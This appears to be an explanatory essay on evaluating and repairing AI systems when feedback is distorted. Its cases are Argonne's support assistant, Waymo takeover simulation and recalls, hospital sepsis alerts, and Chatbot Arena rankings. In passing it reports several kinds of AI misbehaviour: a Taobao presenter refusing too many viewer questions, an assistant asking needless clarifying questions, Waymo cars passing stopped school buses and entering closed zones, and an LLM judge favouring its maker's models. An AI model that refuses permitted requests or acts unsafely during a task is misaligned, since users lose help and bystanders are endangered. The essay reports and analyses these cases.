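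The changes came from new LLM replies. The software reuses a saved reply when the prompt is identical, but changing even one character of the prompt makes the LLM write a new reply. Jiang and colleagues had a related problem earlier with the wider document search. They requested the least random setting, but the service ignored it, and two identical runs produced different search queries for all 78 questions tested. This changed the final diagnosis for 16% of answers, and they now save the queries.

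The null edit casts some doubt on the second and third accepted changes, which each added only three correct diagnoses. Those gains can't be compared directly with 9 and 11, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total. Naming the target cases in advance also reduces the doubt, since random variation would have to improve those particular cases. The evidence for the first change is stronger. It corrected nine diagnoses and made none worse, and because it reused saved judge replies, new random variation can't explain the result.

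Average scores can hide this instability. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making small, harmless changes to test questions, reports that one kind of change left average accuracy almost the same on every model but altered around fifty answers on each. *Compared to What?* (2026) shows that researchers can mistake this instability for bias. In one experiment, swapping genders in prompts changed some answers, but paraphrasing one sentence instead changed almost as many. The paper recommends comparing the effect of any deliberate change with that of harmless rewording, and the Argonne team's null edit provides the same kind of comparison for a repair.

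### Sorting the stored answers

The team ran the original and the improved diagnosis on the same 2,174 stored answers. The number with no assigned cause fell from 900 (41.4%) to 309 (14.2%). In most of the 900 cases, the original check on the retrieved passages had returned no verdict. When a revised check returned verdicts, 198 of these answers, the largest group, turned out to be healthy. Another 150 pointed to missing documentation, 147 to retrieval and 75 to instructions. Jiang and colleagues describe all 900 as failures, although many had nothing wrong with them.

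The cause given for an answer may also be wrong. The experts labelled only 150 answers, which the team chose to cover the different kinds of failure, so their 82% agreement with the final version may not hold for the other 2,024.

The sorted answers are still useful as a work list. One opening question appeared 33 times, and the team grouped such repeats so that a single defect wouldn't dominate the count. The five largest groups with problems concerned job and node counts, network access, logging in and submitting jobs.

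The completion mark on Argonne's support tickets was unreliable. Among 2,211 ticket threads, 18% of those marked complete weren't resolved, and 319 resolved threads were never marked complete. A team that used this mark to measure outcomes would misjudge both kinds of ticket. The Argonne software therefore classifies each ticket again from its text. It also drafts a reply, which support staff must approve before they send it.

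### Two trial repairs

In the largest group of instruction failures, the assistant asked the user a clarifying question although the passages already contained the answer. The team rewrote the prompt and tested it on 288 stored questions with two models.

With the old prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 asked a clarifying question in 145 cases. The number fell to 128 when the team generated new replies with the same prompt, and to 101 with the new prompt. The new prompt should therefore be credited with a reduction of 27, not 44, because the number had already fallen by 17 before the prompt changed. A team that picks a problem because it was common in one run should expect it to be somewhat rarer in the next. For GPT-5.6, the number fell from 68 in the repeat run to 37 with the new prompt.

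The new prompt also made the assistant more likely to make the opposite mistake, which is failing to ask which supercomputer a user means when the user hasn't said. These cases rose from 4 to 9 with Claude and from 17 to 24 with GPT. Jiang and colleagues put the ratio of good changes to bad at about four to one, but a researcher who follows instructions for the wrong machine may lose far more time than one who answers a needless question. They leave experts to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. Replies to the control questions also changed, so the experiment can't show whether the new instruction worked as intended or whether any rewrite of the prompt would have had a similar effect.

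The other repair was a new page about AI coding assistants, five of which had no documentation. The content owner approved the page, and the researchers gave it directly to the LLM. The answers then included 20.2% of the required facts, up from 7.0%. With an unrelated page of the same length, they included 6.0%. This is good evidence that the information had been missing. But the page covered only four of the test questions, and the LLM still left out most of the facts even with the page supplied. Users would probably benefit less, because the live system's search has to find the page first.

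Better retrieval may help the assistant more than writing new documents would. Across the wider set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the document collection. The team has designed a fix for retrieval but hasn't tested it.

In August, a webinar notice from ALCF (2026) said that the system "becomes more effective with every resolved case". By November, the system could draft new documentation, but no draft had passed the final review and entered the live collection. The agent meant to reproduce users' problems on the real machines hadn't run either. There is no evidence yet that this process has given users better answers.

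### When a repair does more harm than good

Any change to instructions can have the kind of side effect that the new prompt had at Argonne. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when the benefit is certain to outweigh the harm. (A harness is the software and instructions around a model.) Let *Z* be the share of tasks that currently fail, and *L* the average improvement on those tasks multiplied by *Z*. Let δ be the largest average change, in either direction, that the team allows on tasks that currently succeed. Then

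overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)δ.

Suppose 20% of answers fail and a repair raises their average score by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so *L* is 0.06. If scores on the other 80% change by no more than 0.05 on average, the possible loss is 0.04 and the repair must help overall. If they can change by 0.10, the possible loss is 0.08, which exceeds the gain, so the repair might still help but the formula no longer guarantees it. The better a system already is, the more room a repair has to do harm, so the cases that should stay the same matter as much as the ones that should improve.

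*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) gives an example from Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service where AI presenters answer viewers' questions. Developers approved each round of edits to the instructions and surrounding software while the model's weights stayed fixed. They tracked accuracy and effectiveness, which measures whether a reply deals with what the viewer wanted. On 482 test cases, the first round raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but lowered effectiveness from 87.16 to 84.16, because the presenter had started refusing too many questions. A second round added exceptions and raised effectiveness to 92.75 without losing accuracy. Two more rounds, which added rules for rare cases and then relaxed some of them, left both scores lower, so the team kept the second version.

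Checking every edit doesn't remove the problem. The automated system in *HarnessX* (2026) rejects any edit that breaks even one task it had previously solved. In one experiment, five similar edits in a row passed this check, but their small side effects accumulated and the sixth edit caused a 14% decline.

Leaving a system unchanged is also risky. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba assistant that answers questions about sport. Its setup was largely fixed, with occasional manual repairs, and its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks. Users asked different questions once the season ended, and over six months the company added three data sources and modified more than 100 data fields. The assistant's replacement turns recurring failures into changes to prompts and model weights, which must pass audits and regression tests. Supercomputer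 software also changes between maintenance periods, so an approval process that takes months could leave Argonne's users with outdated answers.

### Reusing feedback without expert review

A quicker approach is to store users' comments and show them to the model when a similar question comes up. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, by Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2025), describes such a system, FLARE, which they built at the chip maker Intel. Like the Argonne team, they leave the model's weights unchanged, but an LLM does the work that experts do at Argonne.

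If a user writes only "Wrong, it is Donald Trump", the LLM uses the earlier conversation to turn this into a full statement about who is president of the United States. The LLM also separates factual corrections from style advice, merges duplicate or conflicting comments, and discards those that don't seem useful. FLARE stores the result with a cleaned-up version of the original question. When a later question is similar enough, FLARE adds the factual correction to the retrieved passages and the style advice to the model's instructions.

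Pelc and colleagues tested FLARE on an internal Intel assistant for questions about wireless technology, using 210 comments that users had left with thumbs-down ratings over the course of a year. They reworded old questions to make 80 test questions. FLARE found relevant feedback for 76 of them, or 95%, but its answers used the feedback only 61% of the time, according to an LLM judge. In one case, a user had pointed out that a manufacturer used models *a* and *b* but not *c*. FLARE's answer to the reworded question still listed all three.

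Under Argonne's five causes, most of this is a model failure, not a retrieval failure, because the LLM had the correction but didn't use it. Joren and colleagues had also found models giving wrong answers from passages that contained enough information. Pelc and colleagues suspect that simply pasting comments in among the other text makes important details easy to miss. A team that measured only how often the system found the right comment would have thought it nearly perfect.

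Using the feedback more often would help only if the feedback were right. FLARE gives every retrieved comment the same weight, regardless of who wrote it, how old it is or whether other users agree. If a stranger's year-old guess is worded more like the new question than an engineer's correction from last week, FLARE may give the model only the guess.

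## Driver takeovers and hospital alerts, where intervention hides the outcome

People can check the comments in FLARE's store for mistakes by reading the answers they refer to. When a driver takes over from a self-driving car, the car never carries out its own plan, so there is no outcome to check. Hospital alerts have the same problem. Software warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a doctor gives antibiotics. If the patient stays well, either the drugs prevented the illness or the alert was false, and the record looks the same in both cases.

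Neither an override nor a good outcome is therefore enough to show whether the system was right. Before a team can make a test or a training example from such a record, it has to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Car companies do this mainly by simulation. It is harder for hospitals, because they have to estimate the course of an illness over days rather than a few seconds of braking.

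### Replaying a takeover without the human

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, handled takeovers at the time. In 2019, its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator ready to take over. Between January 2019 and September 2020, they also drove 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

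The cars logged their position, speed and acceleration as well as their sensor data. After a takeover, Waymo's engineers used the log to estimate what the car would have done:

1. They ran the driving software in a simulator from the moment before the takeover and let it continue without the human.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
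3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, since the person might have reacted to the car's different movement.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity of the collision from the speed and angle of impact.

More than 99.9% of takeovers ended without contact in the simulation, so a team that treated every takeover as a narrowly avoided crash would almost always be wrong. But the rare exceptions were important. The cars made contact with something 20 times on the road, and another 27 takeovers led to contact only in simulation. In two of the 20 road contacts, the operator had taken over and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse collision without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues therefore counted those two as simulated, for a total of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, and expected none of them to cause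 severe injuries.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stationary car | 1 | 2 |

The takeovers changed the mix of collisions as well as the number. An operator can brake for a driver who runs a stop sign, but can do little about being hit from behind at a red light. Someone who looked only at the collisions that occurred on the road would conclude that rear-end collisions were nearly the whole problem. The most severe collision in the data, in which another car turned left across the Waymo car's path, happened only in simulation.

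Waymo added the takeovers to a library of scenarios for testing later software. Copying the operator isn't always the right pass rule for such a test. Schwall and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the operator decides that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and resumes the original speed. A test that required later versions to do the same would penalise reasonable caution. A better rule would require the car to avoid contact, obey the law and brake no harder than necessary.

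To measure how safely the cars drove in 2019, the engineers simulated the software version that was running at each takeover. Newer software had already benefited from those takeovers, so its results could have been misleading. Testing a model on the kettle case after training on it has the same problem.

### What the simulator assumes about other drivers

In the crossing example, a car behind had no reason to slow because the operator sped up again. If engineers replay that car's recorded path behind a Waymo car that does slow down, it hits the Waymo car from behind. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this kind of replay to stepping into a video, because the traffic moves but doesn't react to the Waymo car.

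The distortion can be very large. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving programs on reconstructed scenes, first with traffic that followed its recorded paths and then with traffic that could react. With fixed traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded vehicle ran into a test car that had left its original path. In 656 matched pairs of runs, reactive traffic cut the collisions that weren't the test car's fault from 195 to 9. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be chance. An engineer using the fixed traffic would have spent much of the time investigating crashes that happened because the recorded vehicles couldn't react.

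Simulating traffic that reacts requires assumptions about how drivers respond, and *AETHER* didn't test whether its simulated drivers behave like real ones. If they brake sooner than people do, the simulator will miss collisions that would happen on the road. At 30 mph, an extra half second of reaction time means a car travels another 22 feet before braking, which is more than the length of most cars. Waymo's 2020 results used models that gave one response to each situation, although real drivers vary and may be looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible responses and giving each outcome a probability.

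Sometimes the assumption about the other driver determines whether the simulation shows a collision. In the head-on case, a driver was travelling the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. That assumption may well be right, but the log doesn't show whether it is.

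Traffic models that learn from recordings have a related weakness. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that when the test car departed from the recording, these models caused collisions far less often than fixed replay, but still much more often than when the car followed the recorded path. The models had learned to imitate recorded journeys, which contain little information about how the same drivers would have responded to something else. One model also scored better on realism than another but reacted slightly worse, so a good realism score isn't enough to show that a simulator is suitable for replaying takeovers.

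A fully reactive simulator can remove the problem that caused the takeover. Suppose a lorry cut in and the operator braked. If the simulated lorry can behave differently, it may stay in its lane, and the new software will pass without having to handle the cut-in. *DRARL* (2025) addresses this by identifying the reason for a takeover and building it into the simulated scene, while still letting the surrounding traffic react. It argues that software trained on fixed replay can become fitted to one sequence of movements, which may make it more dangerous.

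Engineers can check some of the simulator against reality. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reports that Waymo used a closed track to check, for example, that simulated hard braking matched the real car's. Waabi, another self-driving company, runs paired tests in the real world and its simulator. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, and that its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, wants companies to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. The score, which Waabi devised itself, compares how the company's own vehicle drives in the two settings. It doesn't show what another driver would have done if a takeover hadn't happened.

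No real recording can establish what would have happened otherwise, because each event happens only once. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gets exact answers by running the same scripted scene several times in a simulator, changing only the test car's action or whether the critical event occurs. Researchers can then compare a prediction with the alternative outcome, but the other drivers follow a script.

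### Incidents and recalls when nobody is at the wheel

Most of Waymo's driving data now comes from cars with no operator, so there are fewer takeovers to learn from. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes replacing them with a program called the Critic, which searches the driving logs for poor behaviour, and other software that generates a better way to handle each event. Waymo trains on these examples, tests the result in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. By 2026, Waymo was also using feedback from riders and local communities to find problems.

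This is a controlled update, even though much of it is automated. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve release criteria and describes the roles of a steering committee and a safety board in the decision. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so if that model gets a situation wrong, all three could make the same mistake. A separate program in the car checks planned movements against physical limits and traffic laws, which should catch some kinds of shared error but not all.

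Waymo also needs records from after a release, as a fault with school buses shows. US drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account to the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to software dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. The new software changed how they predicted other vehicles' intentions, and some cars then wrongly classified themselves as blocking a stopped school bus and drove on. The feature and the new prediction method could each seem sensible alone, so a regression test would have needed to combine a stopped school bus with a car that classified itself as blocking it.

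Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company released a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining other incidents from January 2026.

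In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging but weak evidence, since somebody has to notice the car and report it for a citation to be issued, and the first known case didn't lead to one. However, the later incidents may have a different cause, which the regulator is still investigating.

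Restricting where the cars go is faster than changing the software. Waymo responded to a problem with flooded roads by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while it developed a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Such restrictions reduce the danger immediately, but cars that avoid floods produce no evidence about whether new software can handle flooded roads. The evidence for lifting the restriction therefore has to come from simulation or a test track.

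Restrictions can also fail to prevent the events they target. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company then restricted freeway driving and later relied on measures such as avoiding mapped construction zones. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* lists seven more events under the date 18 May and argues that this was the third time a quick fix had failed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls in November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz,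 2026) reports that California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier.

### How a useful alert comes to look wrong

A hospital can't rerun a patient's week without the antibiotics. It usually has only the recorded outcome, which the alert may have changed.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the illnesses, so the hospital records only 20. Anyone judging the alert by those records will conclude that it was right about 20% of patients, when it was right about 40%. A more effective treatment would lower that estimate further.

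The same error can get into tests. The treatment saved 20 of the 80 patients who stayed well. If an engineer turns one of those 20 patients' records into a test case with "no alert" as the correct answer, the test will fail every version of the system that gives the warning the patient needed.

This also affects training. A model retrained on these records predicts a 20% risk for patients of this kind. If the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, it won't treat the next 100, and 40 of them will fall ill. Retraining on their records raises the prediction to 40%, so the hospital starts treating these patients again and the recorded risk returns to 20%. Each retrained model fits the previous patients' records but predicts the wrong risk for the next patients.

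Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that a prediction changes what it was meant to predict. A model is at a stable point if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining can reach a stable point if, among other conditions, small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. The example has no stable point, because crossing the 30% threshold abruptly changes what doctors do.

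For instance, doctors could treat more intensively as the predicted risk rises. Let *r* be the predicted risk, and suppose that treatment prevents a share 1.25*r* of illnesses, which is still half when *r* is 40%. The risk in the next set of records is then

*r*<sub>next</sub> = 0.4(1 − 1.25*r*) = 0.4 − 0.5*r*.

Starting from 40%, successive models predict 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, before settling at about 26.7%. Each retraining halves the distance from that value. The stable prediction correctly gives the share of patients who will fall ill with the treatment they now receive, but their risk without treatment is still 40%, and that may be the figure a doctor needs. A doctor who mistakes the first figure for the second may treat too little.

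*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers models that strongly influence their own data. Hardt assumes that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, and proves that retraining with suitable regularisation, which discourages extreme model weights, converges to the direction of that part. For a simple weighted score, getting the direction right means ranking patients in the right order, even if the predicted level of risk is wrong. That would be more useful to a hospital deciding whom to see first than to one deciding whether to treat. It isn't clear how well the assumptions fit treatment decisions in real hospitals.

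### Studies of retraining in hospitals

Records can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used intensive care records to simulate clinicians who accept a model's prediction as their own conclusion. If the model wrongly labels a patient as ill and the clinician agrees, the patient is recorded as a true case, and the updated model learns from that error. When clinicians always accepted the prediction, the false positive rate (the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags) grew with each update. How much it grew depended on how much the clinicians trusted the model.

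Which error is larger depends on the outcome. Treatment can prevent a death, but a clinician's trust in a prediction can't lead them to record a death that didn't happen. Diagnosing a condition such as sepsis involves judgement, so a clinician who wrongly trusts a prediction can add false cases, while treatment can hide true ones. The two errors won't reliably cancel out, because they affect different patients.

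Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects of treatment using 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, 2023). They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023).

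In one scenario, they retrained the death-prediction model once after simulated use. They kept its sensitivity at 90%, so it still flagged nine in ten of the patients who died. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%. Among 900 survivors, each 10-percentage-point drop in specificity would mean 90 more false alarms.

A hospital can have this problem even if it never retrains a model. When Vaid and colleagues built a model to predict deaths from records gathered after a model that predicted kidney injury was in use, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower. When they used both models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Treating a patient for kidney injury can also prevent a death, which makes the death model's warning look false.

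Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. Their study is good evidence that the effect can be large, but it can't be used to predict how large it will be at a particular hospital, because hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much doing so will help. Evidence from real use is scarce. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only 2 of 20 studies evaluated a tool after it had entered clinical use.

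This difficulty has already occurred outside simulations. Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. When researchers developed the fourth version of the score, doctors could already see scores from the third and might have acted on them, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. A patient whose doctor prevented an admission could therefore look low-risk in the data for the new version.

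Leaving a model unchanged also has risks. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on data from 2018 to 2023. The unchanged model averaged 83.0% accuracy, and its performance fell mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average to 85.9%. Retraining every three months brought no further benefit, at 85.7%.

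This doesn't contradict Vaid and colleagues. The admission model helps a hospital plan its beds, and reserving a bed probably has little effect on whether a patient needs one. An alert that leads to treatment is much more likely to change the outcome it predicts. The case for regular retraining is therefore stronger for bed planning than for sepsis alerts. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine still lacks a systematic science of retraining models, so hospitals have little general guidance on such differences.

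### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Clinicians also override alerts by dismissing them. A dismissal shows that someone closed the alert, but not why. The doctor may have examined the patient and disagreed, already started treatment, or stopped reading the alerts.

Excessive alerts make that last explanation plausible. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis model from the software company Epic, which hundreds of US hospitals have used. At one large academic hospital, the model generated alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* points out that staff soon ignore an alert that fires too often. If a team then trains the model to avoid dismissed alerts, the model may stop giving correct warnings that tired staff ignored, as well as false ones.

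When a clinician accepts an alert, that doesn't show the alert was correct. Automation bias can lead clinicians to follow the software even when their own judgement would have been right.

Dismissed alerts don't lead to treatment, so their outcomes are visible, but these patients aren't a fair sample of everyone flagged. Suppose doctors dismiss the alerts for the 50 healthier-looking patients in the earlier group of 100, and 10 of them fall ill. Of the other 50, 30 would have fallen ill without treatment, but only 15 do with it. Only 20% of the dismissed alerts and 25% of all the alerts then appear correct, while the true figure for the whole group is still 40%.

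Individual cases can be more informative. If a patient falls ill soon after a doctor dismisses an alert, the alert was probably right. If the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or another doctor may have prevented the illness by starting treatment for a different reason.

### Recovering the missing outcome

The easiest remedy is to record what happened between the alert and the outcome. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when predictive models are used to keep them useful. At a minimum, the record should include the risk score, the model version, whether staff saw the alert, and what treatment followed and when. Software can store most of this automatically. The reason for the treatment is harder to capture, and asking busy staff to enter it adds work and may produce careless answers.

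Recording the treatment doesn't by itself correct the data. A team could leave out treated patients, but that would remove many of the sickest people, as in the example with dismissed alerts. Adam and colleagues propose rules for discarding records whose labels are probably wrong. This could limit the growth in false alarms, but poor rules will also discard correctly labeled records.

Causal adjustment uses the treatment records to estimate the risk without treatment. In the simplest case, the analyst divides the observed risk by the share of illnesses that treatment did not prevent. For the original 100 patients, this gives 20% ÷ 0.5, or 40%. But if treatment actually prevented only 30% of illnesses, the answer would be 20% ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. With a treatment threshold of 30%, that difference would decide whether the patients were treated.

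Analysts can estimate the effect of treatment by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. The comparison fails if doctors noticed something that isn't in the records, such as a patient looking pale. It also fails if everybody with a high score gets treated, because no similar patients went untreated.

Randomly withholding some alerts avoids most of these assumptions. The software calculates every score but hides a random share of the alerts, and the hospital compares outcomes between patients whose alerts were shown and those whose alerts were hidden. Staff still treat anyone they recognise as ill, so the comparison measures how much the alert adds to ordinary care. It measures the risk without treatment only if staff wouldn't have acted without the alert.

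Withholding alerts can harm patients. To estimate a 40% risk to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the hospital would need to withhold around 92 alerts. If staff treated none of those patients, about 18 would fall ill who would have stayed well with the alert. Ordinary care would reduce that number, but it is hard to justify withholding an alert that staff have good reason to trust. Withholding is easier to justify when the alert is new and its benefit is uncertain, or when patients are close to the threshold.

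Such trials can also take too long. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a randomised trial typically takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date. Even the definition of the illness can change, as it did for sepsis in 2016.

Expert review of a sample is slower per case but doesn't require anyone to withhold a warning. At 20 minutes per chart, 100 charts take about 33 hours of specialists' time. Like the original doctors, the reviewers can't know what would have happened without treatment, so review is a poor way to measure the alert's overall accuracy.

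Chart review is a better way to make test cases than relying on patient outcomes, because reviewers can judge whether the information available at the time justified a warning. They should read only what was in the chart when the software calculated the score. If they also see that the patient recovered, they may mark a good alert as a false alarm.

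## Ranking models from users' votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks LLMs by asking members of the public to compare two answers to the same question. A doctor who acts on an alert can't make a similar comparison, because they can't also find out what would have happened without it. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

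A visitor types any question, and the site sends it to two models. The visitor reads both answers, continues the conversation if necessary, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one set of marking rules. Each vote is a rating, and nobody checks later whether the winning answer was right.

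### From votes to scores

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each LLM a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one should beat the other. On the usual 400-point scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

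where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. If A has 1300 points and B has 1200, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.56, the probability is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A 100-point lead therefore means that A should win about 64 of every 100 votes that pick a winner. A 400-point lead would mean about 91.

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. These scores can be used to compare two models even if users never voted between them directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time. That prediction can be wrong if, for example, C is good at the questions that A handles badly.

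The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change them. A score of 1500 therefore shows only that voters preferred a model's answers to other models' answers, not that the answers are good.

### Small leads and the choice of voters

According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the main text ranking in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 ± 4. These margins are confidence intervals, which allow for the chance that different votes would have given a different score. A 2-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3%. The site would need more than 100,000 direct votes between the two models to distinguish that from an even split.

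Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. By that rule, the two Claude models share first place.

Collecting more votes narrows the intervals without making the voters more representative. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, reports that its users lean towards software developers. It also cites a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

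For example, suppose 70% of votes come from programmers, who prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and 30% come from lawyers, who prefer A only 30% of the time. A wins 51% of the votes and ranks first, although a law firm would be better off with B. If the lawyers' share rises to 40%, A wins only 48% and drops to second, although neither model has changed.

The mix of users on Chatbot Arena has changed over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English questions rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

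### Adjusting for length and formatting

A long answer with headings and bold text can win votes without being more useful. In August 2024, the site introduced a ranking that adjusts for this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. For each pair of answers, they divide the difference in length by the combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) get a value of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33. They calculate similar values for headings, bold text and lists, then estimate the effects of all these features on votes together with the models' scores.

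Suppose model A's answers are usually twice as long as model B's, and A leads by 60 points. If the votes across all models show that being twice as long adds 45 points, A's lead after adjusting for length is 15 points.

Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

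The adjustment can also overcorrect. Explaining each step of a calculation makes an answer longer and may make it more accurate, so removing the effect of length can remove some credit for accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised experiments to separate the effects of length and accuracy.

### Turning live questions into a fixed benchmark

Collecting thousands of votes for every trial version of a model is slow and expensive. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used questions from Chatbot Arena to build Arena-Hard, a benchmark that needs no voters.

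They started with 200,000 questions and removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and anything not in English. Software sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. An LLM then checked each question for seven qualities, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or involving problem-solving. The researchers discarded questions with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose questions averaged fewer than five. They then chose 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two questions from each.

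An LLM judge scores a new model by comparing the model's answers to these 500 questions with those of a fixed older model, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates the two answers against each other on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, because order can influence its choice. The test costs about $20 per model.

A developer can therefore use Arena-Hard to compare ten trial versions for about $200, and a difference in their scores can't come from one version getting easier questions. This makes it much more practical than live voting for checking each change during development.

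However, the benchmark doesn't use the votes of the people who asked the questions. They knew what they needed, while the judge has only the text. The selection also leaves out follow-up questions, other languages and most simple requests, so a model could get worse at these without losing points.

The judge is also biased. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to give more detailed answers, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With an adjustment for style, the same instruction slightly lowered the score, from 41.7 to 39.8. The judge, an OpenAI model, also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its rankings with those of a Google model reduced this bias.

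Arena-Hard still reproduced the human ranking well. Li and colleagues scored each pair of models 1 if the same model was confidently ahead in both rankings, −1 if the rankings confidently disagreed, and 0 if the order was uncertain in either. The average was 90.9% for 20 leading models. It rose to 98.6% when they adjusted both rankings for style and used only human votes on difficult English questions. These averages measure agreement between rankings, so the judge could still have disagreed with many individual votes. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out when votes are combined into a ranking.

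### Llama 4 and the testing of private variants

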